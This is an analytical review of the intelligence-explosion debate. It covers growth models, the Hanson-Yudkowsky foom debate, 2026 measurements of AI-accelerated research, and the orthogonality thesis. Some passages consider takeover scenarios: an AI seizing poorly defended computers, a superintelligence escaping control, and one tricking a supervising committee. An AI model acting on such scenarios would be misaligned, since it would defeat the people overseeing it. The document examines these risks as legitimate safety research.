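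The evidence from chess is just as hard to interpret. When a fixed chess program is given exponentially more computing power, its Elo rating, which measures playing strength, rises only linearly. That looks like evidence against an intelligence explosion. But better software also raised ratings. Deep Blue needed 11.8 billion calculations a second to reach a rating of about 2,700, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 with 2.4 billion, a gain of about 500 points on a fifth of the computing power. Yudkowsky took this as a sign that an AI could improve a great deal without new hardware. A sceptic can answer that human programmers found those improvements, and that getting better at chess never made a chess program better at programming.

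Yudkowsky admitted that he had not turned any of this into a working model. He proposed that somebody write down possible growth curves, discard those that history rules out, and see what the rest imply. He expected the answer to favour an explosion, though he thought early attempts were more likely to produce "Dunno". He declined to predict the decade, and said the climb to superintelligence might take anywhere from seconds to years.

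### The growth equation

A simple equation shows how much depends on the returns. Let *I* be a system's intelligence, measured somehow, and suppose it grows at the rate

d*I*/d*t* = *c* × *I*^*r*.

The constant *c* sets the initial pace, and the exponent *r* represents how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. Doubling *I* multiplies the rate of improvement by 2^*r*, so a system twice as intelligent improves about 1.4 times as fast if *r* is 0.5, twice as fast if *r* is 1, and about 2.8 times as fast if *r* is 1.5.

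Start with *I* = 1 and *c* = 0.1 a year:

| Exponent | Formula for *I* after *t* years | Year 10 | Year 19 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.5 | (1 + 0.05*t*)² | 2.25 | 3.8 | 4 |
| *r* = 1 | e^(0.1*t*) | 2.7 | 6.7 | 7.4 |
| *r* = 1.5 | 1 / (1 − 0.05*t*)² | 4 | 400 | infinite |

In the last row, the first doubling takes almost six years and each later one takes about 70 per cent as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into twenty years. When *r* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and when it is exactly 1, they all take the same time. Much of the dispute is about the value of *r* because a modest change in this exponent can make the difference between steady growth and a runaway.

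This also makes the dispute hard to settle. With *r* at 0.9, 1 and 1.1, intelligence after twenty years would be 6.2, 7.4 and 9.3. These values would be hard to tell apart with any real measurement of intelligence, yet the third curve goes to infinity in year 100 and the others never do. The value of *c* matters too. With *r* = 1 and *c* = 10 a year, intelligence would grow about 22,000-fold in the first year, which anyone living through it would call an explosion even though intelligence would never become infinite.

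Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) used a model in which *r* is 2. In this model, the rate of growth is the effort going into improvement divided by *recalcitrance*, his term for the effort needed for each unit of progress. He assumed effort rises in proportion to *I* and recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so the rate of growth is proportional to *I*². He based the second assumption on Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, supposing that roughly constant effort had sustained it.

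Thorstad pointed out that the effort had not been constant. By 2014, keeping Moore's law going took about eighteen times as much research as it had in 1971. This is a real error, but correcting it changes the model only modestly. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors grew about three-million-fold over those years, and eighteen is only about the fifth root of three million. If the number of AI researchers grew in step with the number of transistors, the correction would lower *r* from 2 to about 1.8, which still gives an explosion. Thorstad's other objection is stronger. The best chips went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers had become 33 million times more intelligent.

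### Harder ideas and slow experiments

Thorstad's general case begins with the burden of proof. Many things grow explosively for a while. A well-known model from 1960 fitted the history of world population with a curve that reached infinity in 2026, but demographers expect population to level off at around 11 billion. An intelligence explosion requires fast growth to last until machines are hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people, and Thorstad thinks such an unusual claim needs unusually strong evidence.

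His main positive reason for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs, and by the 2000s it led to less than one. Replacing human researchers with AIs would not replenish the supply of easy ideas.

The best reply is that AIs could also multiply the number of people fishing. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, sets out the mathematics. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that economists use for research, in which technology *A* improves at the rate

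d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *L*^*λ* × *A*^(1 − *β*).

Here *L* is the number of researchers and *δ* is their productivity. The exponent *λ* is at most 1 and allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. The positive number *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If the number of researchers is fixed, the exponent on *A* is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential.

Now let *A* be the efficiency of AI software, and let AIs do all the research on a fixed stock of computers *C*. Twice the efficiency means that twice as many AI researchers fit on the same machines, so *L* = *C* × *A*. Putting this into the equation gives

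d*A*/d*t* = *δ* × *C*^*λ* × *A*^(1 + *λ* − *β*),

and *r* is therefore 1 + *λ* − *β*. With *λ* at 0.7 and *β* at 0.4, for instance, a fixed human workforce gives an exponent of 0.6, while AI researchers give 1.3. Ideas get harder at every step in both cases, but in the second the workforce grows faster than the difficulty. Diminishing returns alone therefore don't rule out an explosion. What matters is whether *λ* is larger than *β*. Ord adds that the model describes an explosion of labour, not strictly of intelligence, since the researchers become more numerous without becoming any smarter.

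The equation also leaves out bottlenecks, and Thorstad's case is stronger here. If a research project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days of waiting for something that nobody can speed up, then even infinitely fast thinking only shortens it to 10 days. Yudkowsky answered that an AI would choose work with short waits. That would help it avoid waiting for chip factories, but it would still have to test its ideas.

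Luuk (2026) simulated this problem in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*. His agents searched for useful discoveries by testing hypotheses, and more intelligent agents were better at picking which to test. Even an agent that always picked the best available hypothesis needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in the physical world, but 9.4 when tests ran a hundred times faster, as they might in software. Luuk built much of this result into the set-up, because intelligence could never shorten a test or make one unnecessary. Still, the simulation shows that the bottleneck objection is weakest for purely digital work such as improving software, which is where a seed AI would start.

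Thorstad also appeals to physical limits. The transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and pushing more power through a chip overheats it. Nobody in this debate denies that growth must stop somewhere, but the limits of today's chips are a poor guide to how far above the human level it would stop, since better software could do much more with the same chips.

Thorstad's last objection is that exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. For chess and Go, whether the gains are linear depends on how they are measured. Ord points out that Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one. Anyone who says that intelligence will grow a thousandfold should therefore explain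 what quantity they mean, and Thorstad is right that advocates rarely do.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophical critics, concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable but that self-improvement could still change AI systems quickly enough to matter for safety. This seems fair, since Thorstad shows that nobody has established that an intelligence explosion would happen but, as the replies show, he does not rule one out.

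### What the 2026 model adds

Ord's own contribution is to account for the time each improvement takes. The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, but AI developers improve their systems in steps. Ord calls the time each step takes the *generation time*, and he proves that growth can reach infinity by a finite date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough.

He takes one example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the computers they design. Their first doubling of computer speed takes two years. They then think twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. If designing and making a new computer always takes at least a month, speed never becomes infinite. But it still doubles every month once the researchers reach that limit, which is a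 4,096-fold increase each year.

Ord thinks some such minimum is very likely, so he expects faster-than-exponential growth would usually stop short of a mathematical singularity. In the plausible explosion he describes, progress starts at the exponential pace of human research and speeds up as AIs shorten each cycle. It settles into a much faster exponential once the cycles can't get any shorter, then flattens as it nears some ceiling. That ceiling might be the limit of intelligence itself, or something much lower, such as the limit of a particular kind of algorithm.

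He also shows that no measurement over a limited period can prove which kind of growth is under way, because slow progress can later become much faster. He therefore suggests requiring AI companies to report their generation times. He finds little comfort in the absence of a singularity, because even without runaway growth, AI that made research ten times faster would bring a decade's worth of progress each year.

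## Was a sudden takeoff plausible, and what has happened since?

Writers on AI risk call the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a *takeoff*. A hard takeoff takes hours to months, and a soft one takes years to decades. If AI comes to improve itself, the takeoff could be *local*, with one project leaving everyone else behind, or *distributed*, with many projects advancing together across the economy. The early picture of AI risk was most alarming when the takeoff was both hard and local, because a single machine's goals would then decide everyone's future.

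Robin Hanson thought a sudden takeoff very unlikely, and he and Yudkowsky argued about it on Overcoming Bias in late 2008. MIRI later published the posts as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), with a transcript of their in-person debate from 2011. "Foom" is slang for a hard takeoff.

### Engelbart's tools

Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, whose engineers make tools for making tools. They use each improved version to build the next, and keep the results to themselves until they are productive enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked readers to imagine they were venture capitalists and say what would convince them that the plan had even a tiny chance of success. He pointed out that tools have always helped people improve other tools, and that no more than three bursts of such improvement in history had substantially changed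 the growth rate of the world economy.

Hanson then gave a real example. In 1962 the engineer Douglas Engelbart saw that computer tools could be used to build better computer tools, and he assembled a team to do it. By 1968 they could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed, though it had looked as likely as any small team to leave the world behind by improving its own tools. Hanson doubted that it would have helped the team much even to travel forward in time and see modern software. He argued that most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

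Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's process was not recursive enough. A mouse saves a programmer some time but does not improve the brain that does the inventing, whereas an AI that improved its own thinking would become a better inventor. This answers the Engelbart example but leaves much of Hanson's argument unanswered. An AI that can edit itself still has to know what to change, and if that takes thousands of small discoveries, a project working alone has to make all of them.

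Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. Leads grow when winning once makes it easier to win again, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices (he called such designs "lumpy"). They shrink when firms buy from one another, share standards or learn one another's secrets. Yudkowsky accepted the list and added to it, suggesting for example that an AI that took over badly defended computers on the internet might then defend them against other AIs. The two men largely agreed about what would make a takeoff local but disagreed about which conditions would hold.

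### Architecture or content

They disagreed most about lumpiness. Yudkowsky again cited the gap between chimpanzees and humans, and thought another change in design might give one AI the kind of advantage that an earlier change gave humans. Hanson attributed the gap to culture, and thought that gain could happen only once. He believed a capable mind mostly needs a great deal of knowledge, and therefore admired Cyc, a long-running project whose staff typed common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. He also expected the first human-level machines to be *emulations*, human brains scanned in detail and run on computers, which people could build without understanding intelligence.

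Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about trade between AI projects. Yudkowsky thought AIs with different designs could not easily use one another's knowledge, so a leading project would lose little by working alone. Hanson answered that projects that found ways to share would beat those that did not.

This dispute rested on a disagreement about method. Hanson wanted to rely on concepts that economists had already tested on many past innovations. Yudkowsky thought that farming and industry were poor guides because the same human brains had driven both, and that a forecast about better brains had to start from causes. Each had found a real weakness in the other's approach. Hanson was generalizing from only three economic transitions, and Yudkowsky was using concepts that nobody had tested.

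In 2011 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm in New York. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first movers in farming or industry had. Yudkowsky spoke for it and Hanson against, and the audience finished almost evenly divided. Hanson wrote afterwards that the key issue was how large and powerful the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. He accepted that a project that found a big enough insight might find the next one before everyone else put together could, but he didn't expect insights that big to exist.

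Their expectations can be set side by side:

| | Yudkowsky | Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Leading projects | One pulls far ahead | Many advance together, trading parts and knowledge |
| Main source of progress | A few deep insights into architecture | A great deal of accumulated content |
| Hardware | Existing computers may be enough for a good design | Cheap computers make emulations worth running |
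| Speed | Perhaps weeks or hours | An economy that doubles in weeks or months, with gains spread widely |
| Warning signs | Possibly none | Weaker systems in wide use and faster economic growth |

### Several leaders and a lot of computers

Hanson's view has held up better so far on the number of leading projects. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, counted five companies at the frontier of language models: xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI roughly tied on its index of capabilities. But five is a small number, and each company trains its own general models, whereas Hanson had pictured a busy market in specialised parts.

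The dispute over content is harder to judge. Language models get much of their ability from enormous amounts of human writing, which supports Hanson's side. But they absorbed that knowledge through a general learning method, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind than the piece-by-piece entry done by Cyc's staff. He had already claimed some vindication in 2017, when DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing against itself, without human games, and within days surpassed programs trained on them. Go is an unusually favourable case, however, because its rules are exact and a program can play itself as often as needed.

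The brain emulations Hanson expected have not arrived, and Yudkowsky underestimated the importance of hardware. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests AI models, estimated that computing power for AI was growing about threefold a year. The expense of that computing power probably explains why so few companies develop the most advanced AI.

AI began to help with AI research long before it could do that research alone, and this early help could serve as a warning of a takeoff. We would expect this pattern if ability grows in small steps, because a program that makes research ten times faster will usually follow one that makes it slightly faster. By 2026, several groups were trying to measure how much AI had sped up the research.

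### Measuring the speed-up at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

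The number is uncertain, since other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was nevertheless confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the contributions simply add up, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast.

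Outsiders can check little of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also disclosed that one of its team members had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that person's work.

Kwa had approached the question from another direction in July. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. To work out what this meant for research, he used a standard formula from economics,

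*Y* = *C*^*β* × *N*^(1 − *β*),

where *Y* is a researcher's output, *C* is the amount of code, *N* is everything else the researcher produces, and *β* is the share of time that used to go on coding. If *β* is one half and only *C* changes, eight times the code multiplies output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Kwa tried other assumptions about how easily code can replace other work, and the answer barely moved.

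The estimate is much more sensitive to the quality of the code. If AI needs 1.8 times as many lines to do the same job, and speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the estimate falls to about 2. Anthropic warned in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa settled on about 2.5.

Computing power limits how much a company gains from faster researchers. Kwa used a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that overall progress rises with researcher speed to the power 0.55 if computing power is fixed. A researcher speed-up of 2.5 then makes the company about 1.7 times as fast, which matches the rough figure for AI's share above. The agreement is less impressive than it looks because both calculations start from Anthropic's own data, and Kwa says that others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

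Asking people is even less reliable. In a METR trial in early 2025, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but it had made them about 20 per cent slower. METR (2026) later found signs that newer models do speed developers up, but by then many developers were so reluctant to work without AI that the trial's method was no longer reliable. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected the multiple to reach 2.5 in March 2027. METR gave reasons to suspect that these estimates were too high.

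### Which work AI speeds up

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the company's agents completed, without help, an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Success varied widely by type of task. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75 per cent of those that involved writing code for running finished models.

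As Kwa notes, Anthropic had reported in April that its acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" and well short of a doubling. If engineering is easier to automate than deciding what to try, AI can write most of a company's code and still speed up its overall progress only modestly.

### The case for doubt

In September 2026, the novelist and energy investor Ramez Naam published an essay titled *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* His question is fair, since a doubling of one company's rate of progress, measured by its own tests, is far from an explosion. There are also several reasons to question even the doubling.

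Some of the acceleration had other causes. Epoch AI found that capabilities began improving faster around the time companies introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Companies had also begun to use more reinforcement learning (training by reward) and more computing power per answer. But one of Epoch's four measures showed no acceleration. It tested models on unusual machine-learning problems, with five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training had not focused on that kind of task.

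Tests can also overstate a model's ability. A study in METR's *Notes* found that roughly half of the AI-written code contributions that passed a popular programming benchmark's automatic tests would not have satisfied the software's maintainers. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the sudden rise in scores with Anthropic's Mythos Preview, suggests that the model may have been unusually large, in which case progress could fall back towards its old pace. It also mentions Naam's attempt to adjust the model's score for comparison with other models, because Anthropic's internal tests may favour the company's own models.

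METR's later assessment answers part of the sceptical case, because it covers models after Mythos Preview and rules out faster growth in training compute as the explanation. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone could still be read as one jump in otherwise steady progress, but that the unreleased models make this reading hard to maintain. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.) The remaining doubt is mostly whether higher scores mean equally large gains in harder, less clearly defined work, and METR is also uncertain about that.

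### Forecasts and thresholds

In September 2026 more than twenty researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, warned that automated AI research could set off an intelligence explosion. They relied partly on the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did with only light supervision, which rose from 1 to 26 per cent between March and August (Stan 2026, *The window for action may close*). Some tentative extrapolations in their paper suggest that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. A single company might then run an AI workforce equal to millions of top researchers.

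Good's phrase had thus spread from a few enthusiasts to the people running the laboratories, who used it with more qualifications than he had. Olson (2026) explains in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that the signatories thought a year's advances might take only weeks, but that shortages of computing power, diminishing returns or slow training runs could prevent this. They asked for governments to be able to see how far companies have automated their research, and for ways to slow it down.

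Field and colleagues had found similar worries when they interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. The interviews are better evidence of how these researchers reason than of what the field believes, because only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and the recruiters sought people who had worked on AI self-improvement or were recommended by other participants.

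Recent forecasters have tended to guess too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a person 24 hours. By March, METR's estimate for a model released in February was already about 12 hours, though with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

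Anthropic's own policy sets a threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which is crossed when AI plausibly makes overall progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up progress, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version stated this with less confidence, and that METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Although the threshold was numerical and agreed in advance, it took outsiders with access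 to private documents to question the company's claim that it had not been reached.

### From faster research to foom

All of this differs from the scenario Yudkowsky described in 2008, in which one AI understands its own workings, rewrites them, and far surpasses the rest of the world within weeks or hours. In 2026 people and many copies of AI models work together on new models at several competing companies. A large training run still takes a long time, however quickly someone writes the code. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training, though researchers spoke of "signs of life".

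The nearest thing to a seed AI is a test in which Anthropic asks each new model to make some training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic's work as a whole did not speed up 52 times, because training code is only one of the things the company has to improve.

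By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, a company with fixed computing power would need researchers working about 100 times as fast to make a year's progress in four weeks, and about 1,300 times as fast to make it in one. These figures extend the rule far beyond any evidence for it, and better algorithms might make progress less dependent on hardware. Still, they show why a twofold speed-up isn't enough to conclude that a sudden takeoff has begun.

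It could be an early stage of something slower that ends in much the same place. Suppose AI doubles a company's research speed after two years of progress at the old pace. If every later doubling needs the same amount of progress, each takes half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example. If each doubling needs four times as much progress as the last, the next takes four years and the one after that eight. A single measurement of 1.9 is consistent with either pattern. Cotra's remark that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year depends on the acceleration compounding. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

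The present closeness of the leading companies does not guarantee a distributed takeoff either. If one company is three months ahead of another and its research runs at twice the rival's speed for a year, the gap grows to fifteen months of work at the rival's pace. If both companies double their speed, the rival can make up the original gap in six weeks. Much therefore depends on whether the methods spread, which was one of the conditions on Hanson's list. Seventeen of the 25 researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems most useful for research to themselves. Anthropic said its redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

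## Can a very intelligent system have any goal at all?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that a machine could become very intelligent without also becoming good. If it could not, as Yudkowsky had roughly believed in the 1990s, a fast takeoff would be much less alarming. In Bostrom's 2012 wording, "more or less any level of intelligence" can in principle go with "more or less any final goal". He pictured a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other ("orthogonal" means at right angles). Nearly every point on the graph stands for an agent that could exist, including a superintelligence that cares only about counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines.

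Bostrom, like others in these debates, used "intelligence" to mean only skill at reaching goals, which he called instrumental reasoning. He deliberately left out anything else that might go into being reasonable. The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about all his future pains except those on Tuesdays, so he would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom took no side, because the man could still be brilliant at planning, for instance by scheduling all his dental work for Tuesdays.

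The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent system whose goal was to become stupid would not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also noted that a possible combination of intelligence and goal may still be hard to build. Someone who knew how to build a superintelligence might not know how to give it the goal they wanted.

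### The space of possible minds

The idea predates the name "orthogonality thesis". Yampolskiy's survey of possible minds, *The Universe of Minds* (2014), begins with a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. Yudkowsky wrote about the idea on Overcoming Bias, and in *No Universally Compelling Arguments* (2008) he used it to argue that no moral argument, however good, would convince every possible mind.

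He asked readers to consider all the minds that a trillion bits of information could specify, of which there are up to 2 to the power of a trillion. Each one is another chance for a claim that all of them do something to be false, and for a claim that at least one does it to be true. So it would be rash to say that every one of these minds would accept some argument for being kind.

The counting argument is weaker than it seems, because a single principle can rule out every candidate, however many there are. Alan Turing showed that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, so no trillion-bit program can do this. Whether some principle similarly rules out intelligent minds with strange goals is the point in dispute.

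Yudkowsky also argued from physics. Suppose a machine accepts an argument when one of its transistors puts out +3 volts. Somebody could build a nearly identical machine in which a little grey man climbs out of a trapdoor under that transistor at the right moment and changes the output to −3. Nothing in the argument can physically change the output back.

Yudkowsky argued that an AI consists of its code, so there is no separate mind inside it that could reject the code. He was correcting people's tendency to imagine a "ghost in the machine", a reasonable person inside the AI who reads the code and overrules it if it is bad. He listed "Eliezer1996", his younger self, among those who had hoped that an AI left free would find its own way to virtue.

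An opponent can accept the example of the little grey man and still deny orthogonality. People often reject good arguments, and that doesn't make the arguments bad. The opponent might say that the machine with the trapdoor is broken, and that every mind in working order would agree. To answer this, a defender of the thesis has to describe a mind that works properly and still has a strange goal.

### Hume, and how to do without him

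Bostrom drew some support from David Hume, who thought that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Learning that a charity saves lives will not make people donate unless they already want lives saved, or want something else that donating would bring them. If Hume was right, a superintelligence could learn every fact without acquiring a new final goal.

Since many philosophers reject Hume's view, Bostrom described three ways in which orthogonality could be true without it:

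- Some beliefs might motivate by themselves, but a strong enough desire could always outweigh them.
- An agent might become as intelligent as you like without ever acquiring those particular beliefs.
- A powerful system might be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to a belief or a desire.

He made a similar point about morality. Even if there are moral facts that nobody could fully understand without acting on them, understanding them might require some ability other than skill at reaching goals, and a superintelligence might lack that ability.

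All of this shows that refuting Hume would not be enough to refute the thesis, but not that any of these minds could exist.

### Connecting a forecast to an action

The best argument that a very intelligent system could have any goal is a description of how to build one, which Yudkowsky set out in 2013. The design starts with a system that answers a purely factual question, such as how many paperclips there would be if someone took a given action. A good forecaster can answer this without caring about paperclips. A second part then finds the action with the highest answer and carries it out. Together, the two parts form an agent that seeks paperclips, and better forecasts make it more effective. The same design would produce an agent that seeks healthy children if the question were about healthy children instead.

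Yudkowsky's later reference article *Orthogonality Thesis* makes the same point with a story in which aliens offer people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many, and they would remember to eat and do useful research along the way. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake would face the same factual problem, so there seems to be no reason for it to do worse.

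This answer is much better than the little grey man, because nothing in the machine is broken. But the construction could fail in several places.

One possible problem is the search for actions. There are far too many possible plans to ask the forecaster about each one, so the system needs a way to choose which to consider. If choosing well required good values, the forecaster could not be neutral.

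A system's design can also limit which goals it can have. AIXI, devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, is a mathematical ideal of an agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. It needs infinite computing power, but a cut-down version called AIXI-tl does not. Yudkowsky conceded that AIXI-tl can only pursue goals about its own inputs, and that it would be hard to give it a goal such as creating large diamonds out in the world. He answered that the orthogonality thesis requires only that each goal have at least one suitable design, not that every design suit every goal.

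The construction might also fail when the agent starts to rewrite itself, because it would then have to predict what its rewritten self would do. Yudkowsky accepted that if this prediction turned out to be harder for an agent that wanted paperclips than for one that wanted to be kind, that would count against the orthogonality thesis. The designs that theorists had worked out by 2017 could be given any goal, but they needed impractical amounts of computing power.

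Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, thought there was a significant chance that only some goals would remain stable in powerful systems that people could actually build. For example, trainers might only be able to check goals that concern the system's own inputs. Yudkowsky pointed out that this would be bad, because the unstable goals might include the ones that are good for people.

### What a sceptic would have to believe

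When Armstrong posted a draft of *General purpose intelligence* on LessWrong, he explained that it was aimed at philosophers who assumed that a smart enough AI "would figure out the right morality". He wanted them to argue for this instead of taking it for granted.

In the published version of 2013, Armstrong admitted that the thesis is false taken literally. No agent could function if it needed five planets' worth of material to write down its goal, or twenty years to check what the goal was. He therefore defended a narrower claim that excludes unmanageably complex goals and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence.

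He then argued that anyone who denied even this would have to believe that there is some goal no efficient real-world system could pursue. They would also have to believe that evolution could never produce a system with that goal, and that a society that badly wanted to build one would fail even with a million years and vast resources.

Armstrong also argued from *oracles*, superintelligent systems that only answer questions, and do so accurately. If people could build one, they could connect it to an ordinary human-level AI with any goal they liked. The AI would ask the oracle what each course of action would lead to and pick the best, so the pair would amount to a superintelligence with that goal. Anyone who denies that a superintelligence could have any goal therefore has to say that oracles are impossible too. Armstrong assumes that the oracle has no aims that would affect its answers.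 A forecaster that good might have to choose for itself what to investigate, and it could then have goals of its own. The construction would then fail, but that would give no reason to expect the oracle's goals to be moral.

Armstrong distinguished two ways of denying the orthogonality thesis. *Incompleteness* is the claim that no superintelligence people could design could have goals from certain large categories. *Convergence* is the claim that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. Incompleteness is enough to refute the thesis, but anyone who expects AI to become moral by itself has to defend convergence.

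His case against convergence is strong. Designers with immoral aims would try to stop their AI from caring about morality, and convergence would require all of them to fail. And if AIs do not end up with the goals their designers intended, accidents seem more likely to give them different goals than to give them all the same one. He admitted that his arguments are weaker against incompleteness.

Some of Armstrong's other arguments are weaker. He observed that a person with a gun to their head will work hard at almost anything, and suggested putting the gunman and the hostage into one program. But the hostage would have a strong reason to disarm the gunman, and would get better at it as it grew more intelligent. Armstrong conceded a similar problem with having a committee of human-level AIs supervise a superintelligence. This arrangement would fail if the superintelligence could trick any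 committee.

### Possible, easy and likely

Three different claims go by the name of orthogonality:

1. Intelligent minds with almost any goal are possible.
2. Minds with strange goals are as easy to build as minds with decent ones.
3. The minds that people actually build will have goals unrelated to how intelligent they are.

The arguments so far mainly support the claim about possibility. Yudkowsky's "strong form" also says that a paperclip agent need not be twisted or inefficient, but this concerns how well the agent would work once it existed. Giving it the goal is a separate problem. Bostrom said that a goal such as counting sand would be easier to build in than human values. This is plausible if programmers have to write the goal out, because a full description of human values would be very long. It is less obvious if the system learns from human behaviour and writing.

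Armstrong expected the first advanced AIs to come from particular teams using particular methods and aiming at a small part of the space of goals, so the goals of real systems would depend on who built them and how. He thought the orthogonality thesis was mainly a warning to designers that they would have to work carefully on an AI's goals, because making it intelligent would not by itself give it the goals they wanted.

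*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accuses writers on AI risk of a "switcheroo", in which they defend the modest claim that very intelligent systems with bad goals are possible and then draw conclusions that depend on such systems being likely. This is a fair criticism of anyone who argues from the sheer number of bad goals, because a system being possible is no reason to expect it.

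It is less fair to Yudkowsky's argument as a whole, in which orthogonality is only one of several theses. To get from the possibility of a machine with a harmful goal to a real danger, one also has to show that designers are likely to fail to give a machine the goal they intend, that this failure would do great harm, and that nobody could correct it in time. Orthogonality adds that a machine with the wrong goal will not necessarily notice the mistake and correct it.

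Some critics accept that strange minds are possible and argue about which ones will survive. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post, predicts that when AIs compete and improve themselves, those that value intelligence for its own sake will have an advantage. Yudkowsky's reference article contains the reply that a paperclip agent would also study science and improve itself, because doing so leads to more paperclips. Such an agent would fall behind only if wanting intelligence for its own sake worked better than wanting it as a means, which may be true but needs evidence. Even if the post's prediction is correct, the winners would not necessarily be good for people.

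### Two kinds of intelligence

In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2021), the philosophers Müller and Cannon objected that the usual case for danger from AI uses "intelligence" in two senses. They accept that a superintelligent AI could escape human control, but only if it has *general* intelligence, like a human's but greater. They also accept that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, but only for *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. If the word means something different in each premise, the conclusion does not follow.

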